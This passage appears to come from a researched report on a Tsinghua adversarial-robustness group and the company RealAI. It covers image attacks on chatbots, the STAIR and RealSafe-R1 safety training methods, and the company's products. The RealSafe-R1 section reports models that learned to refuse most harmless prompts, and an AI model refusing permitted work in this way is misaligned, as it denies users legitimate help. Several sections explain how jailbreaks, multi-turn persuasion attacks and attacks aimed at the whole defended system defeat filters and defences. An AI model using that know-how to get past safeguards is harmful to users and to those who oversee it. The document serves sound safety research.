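| Open-Sora 1.1 | None | 52.1 | 49.8 | 3.2 |

Filtering the finished video seems to work well against pornography, but it did not make Gen2 or Stable Video Diffusion safe in general. The other three models had low figures for temporal risk because, according to Miao and colleagues, only Pika was good enough at continuous changes to produce such videos. They infer a trade-off between capability and safety and expect better models to be riskier unless developers act. Four models are thin evidence for a general rule, but *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) also reports a trade-off between video quality and safety in five models that generate video from an image and text.

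The study also found that GPT-4, its automated judge, sometimes missed disturbing content. GPT-4 examined one still per second, while at least three people watched each video in full. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings was above 0.8 for eight of the 12 risks but only 0.60 for disturbing content. In that category, reviewers found 97.8% of Pika's videos unsafe, while GPT-4 flagged 73.4%.

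### Do the 2023 weaknesses persist?

Chatbots released in 2025 and 2026 still misdescribe altered images. Many of the newer attacks also go further than the one on Bard by trying to make the chatbot describe a particular second picture rather than just misdescribe the first. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. The best earlier attack in the same test averaged 45.2%.

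Newer model versions are not always harder to fool. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), one attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing an altered image of a panda as a dog, though these examples were selected and don't give a success rate.

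*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) lists the Tsinghua method among earlier attacks on large vision-language models, and Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* adapts it for the company's own tests.

The attacks and the definition of success have both changed since 2023, so these percentages don't show that chatbots have become easier to fool. Researchers now often score how similar the chatbot's description is to a description of the target picture, and count scores above a cut-off as successes. With a strict cut-off of 0.9 out of 1, the strongest attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on only 3.3% of pictures for GPT-5.2 and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average scores were 0.43 and 0.61, so many descriptions probably matched the target in part.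 The success rate against Claude rose to 15.0% when it had extra reasoning time.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how the question to the model is worded. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that one attack on GPT-4o succeeded 50% of the time when the researchers asked whether the picture showed the correct object, and 67% when they asked what the main object was. For Qwen2-VL, an open model, the yes-or-no question gave the higher rate, 89% compared with 79%.

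Some evidence suggests that models are becoming more robust. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and captions, then asked small versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 whether the pictures matched the captions. The GPT-5 versions were more robust. However, this task differs from describing a picture, and the large GPT-5.6 models remain vulnerable to stronger attacks.

Whether a model gives unsafe answers has to be tested separately, and the results depend heavily on which attack is used on which model. *PHANTOM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were highly robust to the attack that worked best on almost every other model, but particularly vulnerable to another.

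## 2023–2026: from robustness research to language-model safety training

After 2022, most of the Tsinghua researchers who had attacked and defended image classifiers began working on language models. Their two main safety training methods, STAIR and RealSafe-R1, made small open models refuse far more harmful requests, though in one test RealSafe-R1 also made the smaller models refuse most harmless ones. Neither method is a form of adversarial training. The researchers used their older methods mainly to test language models. In 2025, members of the group designed an attack to get through entire language-model defences, and it reduced the measured robustness of four defences to 2% or less.

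### Who moved, and to what

Yinpeng Dong's publications show the shift toward language models. In 2022 he published at least eleven papers, ten about images or 3D objects and one about hidden triggers in text models. In 2025 he published at least twelve, including five about language models and four on his older subjects, such as adversarial patches. Those four were all journal articles. An older Tsinghua University page lists his interests as machine learning and its uses in computer vision, and more recently the trustworthiness of generative models. His current Tsinghua page lists large-model safety and alignment.

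| Researcher | Main subjects before 2023 | Main subjects since 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yinpeng Dong | Transfer attacks, ARES | Multimodal benchmarks, safety training, jailbreak tests |
| Hang Su | Transfer attacks, ARES | Jailbreak tests, training against factual errors |
| Xiao Yang | Attacks on face recognition | 3D masks, jailbreak tests, STAIR |
| Yichi Zhang | Attacks on object detectors | MultiTrust, STAIR, RealSafe-R1 |
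| Huanran Chen | Generalisation of image models | Transfer attacks, diffusion classifiers, robustness bounds for language models |
| Tianyu Pang | Ensemble diversity, center loss, adversarial training | Jailbreaks, then reasoning and video models |

Pang moved furthest from the group and its subject. He finished his doctorate in 2022 and went to Sea AI Lab, where he worked on generative models and co-wrote two papers on jailbreaks in 2024. In January 2026 he announced a move to Tencent, according to Sun (2026), in *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan*. Hunyuan is Tencent's family of large models. According to KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan*, he would lead work on multimodal reinforcement learning, starting with generative models. His 2026 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Pang, Tianyu* include work on video, general reasoning and training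 algorithms for neural networks.

Yichi Zhang, a doctoral student of Jun Zhu, led the group's work on safety training for language models. Huanran Chen, who had helped develop the group's earlier common-weakness attack and diffusion classifier, later applied similar methods to text.

### STAIR: reasoning before refusing

Safety training usually teaches a language model to refuse a harmful request at once. The refusal then depends heavily on the first few words of the answer, so a jailbreak that keeps the model from starting with a refusal often makes it produce the harmful content. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, to analyse the risk of a request before answering it. Eight of the ten authors were at Tsinghua, and four, including Dong and Zhu, listed RealAI as an affiliation.

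#### Learning the format

The researchers first used GPT-4o to rewrite existing answers as a series of reasoning steps followed by a final answer. Each step has a title and a detailed explanation, and the final answer is a clear refusal if a serious risk comes up in the steps. They then fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 of these examples, half about safety and half about ordinary helpfulness. Prompting the models to reason step by step without this training did not make them safer.

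#### Searching for better reasoning

The fine-tuned model then produced its own training data through Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. From each reasoning step, the model writes several possible next steps and continues until it reaches a final answer. The algorithm scores the answer, passes the score back to every step that led to it, and spends more time on promising branches.

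The model itself rates each final answer for helpfulness H and safety S, both between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues combined the ratings in one reward:

$$R(H,S) = S \cdot H + 2S = S\,(H+2)$$

Since H + 2 is never below 1, every safe answer has a positive reward and every unsafe one a negative reward. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, because detailed instructions for a crime are worse than vague ones. Some invented ratings for answers to a harmful request show the effect:

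| Answer | S | H | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed harmful instructions | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Vague harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Plain refusal | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal with useful safe advice | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When safety is not in question, S stays at 1 and the reward is H + 2, so the search favours the most helpful answer. But the formula can favour unnecessary refusals. A completely unhelpful refusal with S = 1 scores 1, while a completely helpful answer with S = 0.3 scores only 0.9. The self-rating is another weak point, because a model that rates a harmful answer as safe will reward it.

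#### Training on pairs of steps

The researchers next took pairs of steps that followed the same earlier reasoning but had clearly different scores. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that makes preferred text more likely and rejected text less likely. For a request x, earlier steps s, a better next step z^w and a worse one z^l, the loss is

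$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^w|x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^w|x,s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^l|x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^l|x,s)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability the model being trained assigns to a step, π_ref is the probability it assigned before this round of training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preferences count. The model then generates new search trees and is trained on them, for three rounds in total. Each round used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the last two rounds added some jailbreaks.

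These rounds resemble adversarial training because the data changes as the model improves, but STAIR does not search for new attacks. It takes its jailbreaks from an existing collection and generates only new answers to them, so it is preference training with a better source of examples.

#### Results

The table gives the results for Llama. The first column of figures is the model's average score under two published jailbreak methods, PAIR and PAP, on a scale where 1 is best. The second is the share of harmful requests from real users that the model refused. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's and how many school maths problems the model solved.

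| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Resistance to jailbreaks | Harmful requests refused | Wins against GPT-4 | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.47 | 50.7% | 9.2% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO, a safety-focused form of DPO | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| Self-rewarding DPO | 0.46 | 49.8% | 26.4% | 88.1% |
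| STAIR, format training only | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR, three rounds | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

STAIR improved safety more than any baseline did and made answers more helpful. On Qwen, the jailbreak resistance score rose from 0.38 to 0.85 and the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 20.1% to 26.3%, while maths performance fell slightly.

About half of the gain in jailbreak resistance on Llama came from the format training, which used answers rewritten by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The baselines trained on ordinary conversational answers, so some of STAIR's lead may come from better training text. The later rounds used no outside model, so their gain from 0.65 to 0.88 is better evidence that the search helps. Repeating the process mattered most, since a single round on all the prompts reached only 0.73. Training on individual steps instead of whole answers made a much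 smaller difference, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.67 after one round.

The main results don't show how often the model refuses harmless requests. A test of whether models handle private information appropriately gives indirect evidence, because Zhang and colleagues attribute SACPO's very low score of 0.05 to needless refusals. Llama trained with STAIR scored 0.74, compared with 0.42 for the original model. But Qwen's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round of STAIR training, as its refusals of harmful requests rose sharply.

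#### Search at test time

Zhang and colleagues also used the search trees to train a separate model that judges unfinished reasoning. To answer a question, the system can then generate several lines of reasoning, drop the weak ones early and continue the best, though this takes more computing time. This method raised Llama's jailbreak resistance from 0.88 to 0.94, about the same as Claude 3.5's and far above GPT-4o's 0.38. More search also raised the share of wins against GPT-4 by over three points.

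The comparison with Claude covers only two jailbreak methods, neither designed to defeat STAIR. A good score in such a test may not hold against new attacks. *Breaking the Ceiling* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with STAIR, reported a new attack that succeeded against Claude 3.5 more than 90% of the time, where earlier methods had failed completely. The group's early image defences had also withstood existing attacks before failing against new ones.

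### RealSafe-R1: adding refusals to DeepSeek's models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, along with smaller models trained on R1's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes R1's safety without external filters as moderate and comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The STAIR results are roughly consistent with this comparison, but both models scored poorly for jailbreak resistance, R1 at 0.31 and GPT-4o at 0.38. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, found that R1 gave harmful answers to many unsafe prompts. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than the company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

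In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released safer versions of the smaller models that April. The name reflects RealAI's involvement. Three of the six authors, including the first two, listed the company as an affiliation. Dong, the last author, listed only Tsinghua.

#### Making the training data

The researchers noticed that R1's reasoning often included the risks of a harmful request, but the model still answered it. They therefore collected requests that any model should refuse, and instructed R1 to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly if it found obvious ones. They discarded every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks.

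OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a similar method, also gives the model written safety policies to reason about. When Zhang and colleagues gave R1 such policies, it sometimes classified a harmful request under a less strict policy and then answered it, so they kept the simple instruction.

They then fine-tuned five models on the examples in a single pass of fewer than 120 updates, without tree search, preference training or adversarial training. R1 had written the examples, so they matched the style of reasoning the smaller models had already learned. The researchers expected this match to protect the models' other abilities.

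#### Safer models that refuse too much

Each cell gives the result before and after training. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous. The last column averages scores on four tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model size (parameters) | Harm score, plain requests | Harm score, PAIR jailbreak | Harmless prompts fully answered | Reasoning |
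| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 78.4% → 18.4% | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| 7 billion | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 90.0% → 9.6% | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| 8 billion | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 90.8% → 56.8% | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| 14 billion | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 94.0% → 74.8% | 68.0 → 69.1 |
| 32 billion | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 94.0% → 79.2% | 71.0 → 69.9 |

In this test, the models stopped complying with plain harmful requests, and the jailbreak became much less effective. Results were weaker on WildChat, a set of requests from real conversations, where the largest model still fully answered 31.8% of harmful requests, down from 49.8%.

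Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of harmless prompts as slight, but their own figures seem to contradict this. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 98.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 88.8% of its safe ones, so it had learned to refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous. The largest model refused a harmless question about how to carry out a risky plan. Most everyday questions sound less alarming, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than these figures suggest. The models probably refused harmless prompts because every training example ended in a refusal, and the researchers say they intend to add harmless requests.

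The 8-billion-parameter model from SafeChain, a competing method, fully answered more of the harmless prompts than RealSafe-R1 did (97.6%), but it refused far fewer of the unsafe ones (25.0%, compared with 87.0%).

The claim that the models kept their reasoning ability is nearly right. The paper's averages rose for four of the five models, but they include TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, on which every model improved. Without TruthfulQA, the averages fell for four of the five by 0.8 to 1.9 points. All five did worse at programming, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. These losses are small compared with the gain in safety, and the increase in needless refusals is a much bigger drawback.

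According to Dong's Tsinghua University page, STAIR reached the best security level among commercial models and contributed to DeepSeek-R1's safety alignment. The first claim is based on tests with two attacks, in which STAIR performed about as well as Claude 3.5. The second probably refers to RealSafe-R1, which uses STAIR's way of choosing prompts but not its search or preference training. Neither the STAIR paper nor the RealSafe-R1 paper reports that DeepSeek used the method in its own models.

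Dong continued to study needless refusals. In September 2025 he co-wrote *Oyster-I*, whose subtitle calls for "constructive safety alignment" that goes beyond refusal.

### Worst-case robustness for text

The group's older expertise shows most clearly in Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Four of the five authors, including Dong and Zhu, were at Tsinghua. The paper examines how well a defence would hold up against the best possible attack, even if nobody has found that attack yet.

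Nobody can calculate a large model's robustness directly, but an attack gives an upper bound and a mathematical proof gives a lower one, as with image classifiers. A limit on pixel changes makes no sense for text, so Chen and colleagues limited the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the attacker may replace or add.

#### The upper bound: attacking the whole system

Chen and colleagues tested seven defences. Four always treat the same input in the same way. One of these rejects text that looks unnatural, and the other three add reminders, examples of refusals or specially trained text to the prompt. The remaining three defences change the input at random. The attacker could add 20 tokens to each of 50 harmful requests.

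In the black-box test, the attacker designed the added text on the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one. In the white-box test, the attacker directly attacked the model and defence together. The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3-8B still refused.

| Defence | Black-box | White-box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals | 100% | 0% |
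| Safety reminder | 98% | 0% |
| Specially trained text | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |

The first four defences looked almost perfect until the attacker took them into account. The group's 2017 denoiser had failed the same way. In a further experiment on the filter for unnatural text, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when it targeted the whole system and 8.0% when it ignored the filter, with equal search time.

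Gradients, the basis of the momentum attack, were less useful here. Using them to choose tokens lowered the success rate from 88.0% to an average of 42.7% across three runs, which ranged from 4% to 82%. This is probably because an attacker can change a pixel slightly along a gradient but has to replace a whole token. The principle of attacking the complete defence therefore carried over to text better than the group's best-known technique did.

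The 0% figures overstate the danger somewhat. The test counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals, without checking whether the answer was harmful. The attacker also had more information than most real attackers have. Chen and colleagues say the defences may still be useful in practice.

The researchers also distrust the high white-box scores of the random defences. Adding twenty tokens is enough to make a safety detector classify a harmful request as harmless, so true robustness should be low. Randomness makes it hard to identify which changes help the attack, so the attack probably misses many that would work. Random defences for images had caused the same problem.

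#### The lower bound: a proof about a safety detector

For the random defences, Chen and colleagues calculated a lower bound with randomised smoothing, a method from image classification. An earlier paper from the group, *Diffusion Models Are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), had used similar proofs for diffusion classifiers. It guaranteed correct answers on over 70% of CIFAR-10 images for any change with an L2 norm below 0.5.

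For text, the proof covers a detector that decides whether a request is harmful, not the chatbot itself. The method makes many random copies of the request x, masks each token with probability β, and averages the detector's verdicts to get a score g(x) between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. In a share β^d of the copies, the masks cover all the replaced tokens, so the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. At worst, the attacker changes the verdict on all the other copies. The score for the altered request x_adv therefore satisfies

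$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d)$$

With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, the masks cover both tokens in only 1% of copies. The formula then gives a guarantee only if the detector recognises more than 99% of the masked copies of the original request as harmful. Chen and colleagues derived a similar but more complicated bound for defences that replace tokens at random instead of masking them.

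A detector based on GPT-4o, with random replacement, had an average guarantee of 2.02 tokens. One based on Llama-3-8B reached 1.54 with replacement and 1.82 with masking. Because the requests were short and replacing a few words can remove their harmful meaning, the researchers estimated that an average guarantee above 2.12 tokens would not make sense. In a separate test of added text, the Llama detector's guarantee with random replacement was 6.41 tokens. That figure covers only replacements inside a padded region of fixed length, so it does not protect against an attacker who adds text of any length.

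The guarantees also depend on an extremely sensitive detector, which raises an alarm when the average score exceeds 0.000046. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold using harmless prompts, but say this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. In a test of several configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average guarantee to zero. Each certificate also required a million random copies of the request. The proof is sound, but it covers a much smaller range of attacks than a deployed chatbot faces.

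### Newer attacks and other training methods

Other recent papers by members of the group continue its work on black-box attacks, using language models to search for inputs. In 2019 the group's attack on face recognition needed thousands of queries. *AutoBreach* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Xiao Yang, Su and Dong, reports an average success rate above 80% with fewer than ten queries on several chatbots. Some prompts made for GPT-4 also worked on OpenAI's later o1-preview. The group had previously studied this kind of transfer between models with images.

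*Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Dong co-wrote, studies attacks that spread persuasion over a four-turn conversation. Like STAIR, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, but to find weaknesses rather than better reasoning. The attack succeeded almost every time on major open and closed models, with an average of 2.46 queries. The more resistant of the six models tested were each sensitive to different kinds of persuasion. A safety test that evaluates each message separately would miss such attacks.

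The group's work on factual errors has less to do with robustness. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies ordinary preference training, with no attacker involved, to a model's own answers to simple factual questions. The researchers built a set of 181,000 Chinese questions in 21 subject areas and report that accuracy also improved in other languages and on other tasks.

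Dong, Yichi Zhang and others also presented DeceptionBench, a benchmark for deceptive behaviour by AI systems, at NeurIPS 2025. Deception is a different problem from the one STAIR and RealSafe-R1 address, because a model that refuses every harmful request can still mislead its user.

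## 2018–2026: RealAI's founding, products, customers and funding

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) was founded in July 2018 to make neural networks more dependable, and one of its first products tested them for weaknesses. In July 2026 it announced that it had raised several hundred million yuan, mainly to build secure systems around large models. Members of the Tsinghua group worked with RealAI for most of that period, so its history is some evidence of whether customers would pay for their expertise. Most of the published figures about the company come from RealAI itself, and outsiders can check very few of them.

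### The founders and Tsinghua

Tian Tian is RealAI's chief executive. Preqin's investor database lists Bo Zhang as chief scientist. Jun Zhu's formal role is less clear, although he gave RealAI as an affiliation on several papers. He co-founded Shengshu, which makes the video generator Vidu.

The company usually describes itself as founded "relying on" (依托) Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. RealAI (2025) used the phrase in a recruitment notice, and it appears again in news of the 2026 funding. China Daily reported in March 2021 that Tsinghua had incubated and backed the company. So the university clearly sponsored RealAI, but that doesn't mean it owns shares, and the 2026 news mentions no university stake. (One English-language report credits Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which is a different body. The Chinese name printed beside it is the right one.)

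Craft's company profile *RealAI* lists a head office in the Tsinghua Science and Technology Park and a second office in Shenzhen. RealAI's researchers also co-wrote papers with the Tsinghua group, including those on the 2019 robustness benchmark and the adversarial glasses.

### What "third-generation AI" means

RealAI says its purpose is to develop third-generation AI. Zhang, Zhu and Hang Su explained the term in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards Third-Generation AI"), a 2020 review article in a Chinese science journal. The first generation is symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a computer to reason with. It dominated the field until the 1980s. The second is connectionism, which uses neural networks that learn from examples. It grew from the 1990s and had almost replaced symbolic AI by 2020.

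Zhang, Zhu and Su argue that each approach imitates only one side of the human mind and that neither can reach real intelligence alone. The third generation would combine them, using new theories to make AI explainable and robust. A network that labels an adversarial image of a panda "gibbon" has no separate knowledge of animals to check the label against. A system that could reason that the arms are too short for a gibbon and the fur is the wrong colour might catch the mistake.

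This research programme is ambitious, and RealAI's products are only loosely connected to it. The company's slogan borrows the article's goals (safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible) almost word for word, but none of the product descriptions mentions combining symbolic reasoning with neural networks. The closest feature is probably a guardrail that checks a language model's answers against written rules, which is a much simpler idea.

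### RealSafe and the testing of classifiers

RealSafe, the company's testing platform, is the product closest to the group's research. In their slides for the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, Dong and colleagues also used the name RealSafe for their own adversarial machine learning research platform, apparently the software that the group released as ARES. The shared name suggests that the research tool and the product started out together, but it does not prove that the company sold the same code.

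By March 2021 RealAI had upgraded the commercial version. According to China Daily, it could attack and defend a customer's algorithms and look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model during training. For example, a face recognition model might work normally except that it identifies anyone wearing a certain badge as the building manager. Ordinary test photographs would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the badge.

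One common way to find a backdoor is to search for its trigger. For each label t, the tester looks for the smallest patch that makes the model answer t whatever else is in the picture:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[J\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,\; t\big)\right] + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

Here p is the pattern on the patch, m is a mask marking where the patch covers the picture x, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss J is low when the model outputs t, and λ controls how much the search favours small patches. If nine labels need a patch that covers a quarter of the picture and the tenth needs only 1%, the tenth label probably has a backdoor. RealAI may use a different method, but this one is nearly the same computation as an adversarial patch attack, so the group's skills would have applied directly.

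China Daily compares RealSafe to antivirus software and firewalls. The comparison makes the product easy to understand but overstates the protection it offers. An automated platform runs attacks that its makers already know, so a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for that model.

The newspaper also calls RealSafe the world's first enterprise-level AI security platform. Free attack libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and ART already existed, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as "enterprise-level".

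### RealSecure and private data

RealAI's next product, RealSecure, lets organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. It had little to do with adversarial examples. Suppose a bank knows its customers' incomes and a phone company knows their bills. A model trained on both might predict unpaid loans better than a model trained on either alone, but neither company wants to hand over its records.

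Secret sharing is one solution. Each company splits every number into two random-looking parts and sends them to two separate computers. If x is the bank's number and y the phone company's, then

$$x \equiv x_A + x_B, \qquad y \equiv y_A + y_B, \qquad x + y \equiv (x_A + y_A) + (x_B + y_B) \pmod{M}$$

where M is the point at which the count starts again from zero. Take M as 100. The bank splits 30 into 82 and 48, which add up to 130 and therefore count as 30. The phone company splits 45 into 11 and 34. Computer A adds 82 and 11 to get 93, and computer B adds 48 and 34 to get 82. Their results add up to 175, which counts as 75, the correct total. Neither computer has learned the 30 or the 45, provided that the two do not compare notes.

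Multiplication is harder because the computers must exchange more random-looking numbers for every product, and training a model takes a great many products. Programmers therefore used to need some knowledge of cryptography to write such software. China Daily describes RealSecure as the first privacy-preserving machine learning platform that works at the level of the compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A programmer writes an ordinary machine learning program, and RealSecure converts it into a distributed, private one. RealSecure may use secret sharing or a related technique.

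Within three years of its founding, RealAI was selling RealSecure, which protects data from business partners. This product could not have come from the company's best-known research, the Tsinghua group's robustness work, which protects models from altered inputs.

### Detecting fakes

RealAI released DeepReal 2.0, a new version of its deepfake detector, and RealSafe 3.0 in July 2023, according to Preqin. Deepfake detectors are usually classifiers that detect traces of editing or generation, such as unnatural edges around a swapped face or features that change from one video frame to the next.

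The group's members knew a lot about fooling face recognition systems. They also knew that a detector is a neural network like any other, so someone who makes a fake can add a small perturbation to hide it. A detector that works well on ordinary fakes may still fail against a person who is trying to get past it, so it needs adversarial testing of its own.

RealAI then released RealBelieve, a detector for ordinary users, on Friday 21 June 2024, according to Sun (2024). As with older detectors, users could upload text, images, video or audio for checking. They could also install a browser plugin that warned them about suspected AI-generated content as they read, and the product could check faces in a live video stream. It was still in beta testing.

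TMTPost illustrates a possible use for the live check with a fraud from earlier that year, in which criminals used a deepfake of a finance chief in a video conference to steal HK$200 million from a company in Hong Kong. An employee on such a call has no file to upload and has to decide within minutes.

A tool that checks everything a person sees needs a very low rate of false alarms. If a share π of the content is fake, and the detector flags a share r of the fakes and a share f of the genuine items, the chance that a flagged item really is fake is

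$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 2% of the images in someone's browser are fake, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 2% of genuine images. Out of 1,000 images, it would flag 18 fakes and about 20 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong, and many users would soon ignore them. If a bank used the same detector only on suspicious transactions, a much larger share of the warnings would be right, because fakes would be more common among the images it checked.

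TMTPost does not report either error rate for RealBelieve. It repeats the description of the product as the world's first to detect AI-generated content in real time, but does not compare it with any named competitor.

### Products for large models

In April 2024 RealAI had two main product lines, which Notrice (2024), in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*, calls the "Large Model Security Base" and the "AI-generated Content Detection Base". The first deals with risks inside a model, such as unsafe answers, and the second with how people use a model's output.

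RealAI had also started to sell language models. Notrice mentions a "policy large model" already in use in Beijing, apparently for answering questions about government policy. RealAI's May 2025 recruitment notice described its business as AI security and large-model applications for particular industries. The company wanted engineers to integrate and speed up its own large-model platform, and computer vision engineers to work on generating and detecting synthetic media.

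The research connection continued in this period with RealSafe-R1, a set of safety-trained language models that reuses the name of the old testing platform.

By August 2026 the company was selling products for both attacking and defending language models. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), a short profile of the company, RealAI had developed "red-team models" that test the leading large models with adversarial inputs. A red-team model is typically a language model that writes attacks, tries them on a target and uses the target's answers to write better attacks. The Tsinghua group had published work of this kind, including AutoBreach in 2025, but the newspaper does not say whether RealAI uses it.

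For defence, RealAI sells guardrails, which are separate filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs. The profile lists hallucinations, bias, leaked data and malicious instructions among customers' problems, and says the guardrails keep a model's output trustworthy, controllable and within the rules. These aims go well beyond resisting attacks, because a model can also give a false or forbidden answer to an innocent question.

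Guardrails have an obvious appeal. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a guardrail blocks 90% of the rest, the share that gets through should be

$$(1-0.9)(1-0.9) = 0.01$$

or one in a hundred. But this sum assumes that a request which fools the model is no more likely than any other to fool the guardrail, and an attacker will look for requests that fool both. The filter for unnatural text that the Tsinghua group tested in 2025 failed completely against such an attack. RealAI's guardrails may well be better than that filter. Beijing Youth Daily gives no test results, so its readers have no way to know.

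Tian told the newspaper that the company also wants to develop security products for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

### Who the customers are

RealAI's claims about the number of its customers have varied:

| Date | Customers | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Over 300 | "Leading enterprises", including national ministries and banks |
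| June 2024 | Over 100 | Government, finance and other sectors |
| May 2025 | Several hundred | Including national ministries and state-owned companies |

The first figure comes from Notrice, the second from Tian's remarks to TMTPost and the third from the recruitment notice. The first two are only two months apart, but both could be true, since a company with 300 customers also has more than 100, and "served" could include free trials and single tests. Preqin lists more than 300 employees for RealAI in 2024, so someone may have confused the employee and customer counts, although the later notice makes that less likely. The April description also counts ministries as enterprises, which suggests loose wording.

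All three claims include government and finance. The recruitment notice adds education and security (安防, which usually covers surveillance cameras and access control), while Notrice adds infrastructure. Craft lists the company's markets as finance, industry and public safety.

No customer is named in any of the three claims. The policy model in Beijing is the most specific example, but Notrice does not name the agency that uses it. Listing public safety and security as sectors does not establish sales to police forces, though one would expect to find them there. No contract or tender award naming RealAI has been found that confirms sales to the police, a ministry or a bank. This is only weak evidence against the company's claims, because public bodies often buy complete systems from large contractors, which then buy the security software from other suppliers, and private customers don't have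 to publish tenders.

Official recognition of RealAI is better documented than its sales. In September 2022 the government named it a "little giant", a status for small companies with specialised technology, according to Preqin. RealAI, Baidu and Tencent were also among five organisations that helped a state research academy write *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020), a framework for AI security. Both facts show that officials took the company seriously, which must have helped it sell to public bodies, but they don't show how many became customers.

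### Funding

Preqin counts four completed funding rounds for RealAI in an entry that covers events up to April 2024. That month, RealAI announced a strategic round whose investors included the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Notrice reports that the company would use the money to develop general AI security products and to sell secure, controllable large models, but does not give the amount.

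The next two rounds, B1 and B2, became public together on 21 July 2026. ChinaVenture's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026) names six investors and indicates that there were others:

- Xinglian Capital (星连资本)
- a digital trade fund that belongs to China Merchants Group, a state-owned conglomerate
- Zhuoyuan Asia (卓源亚洲)
- Zhuoyuan Capital (卓源资本)
- Fudi Venture Capital (福迪创投)
- a seed fund for Tsinghua alumni (水木清华校友种子基金)

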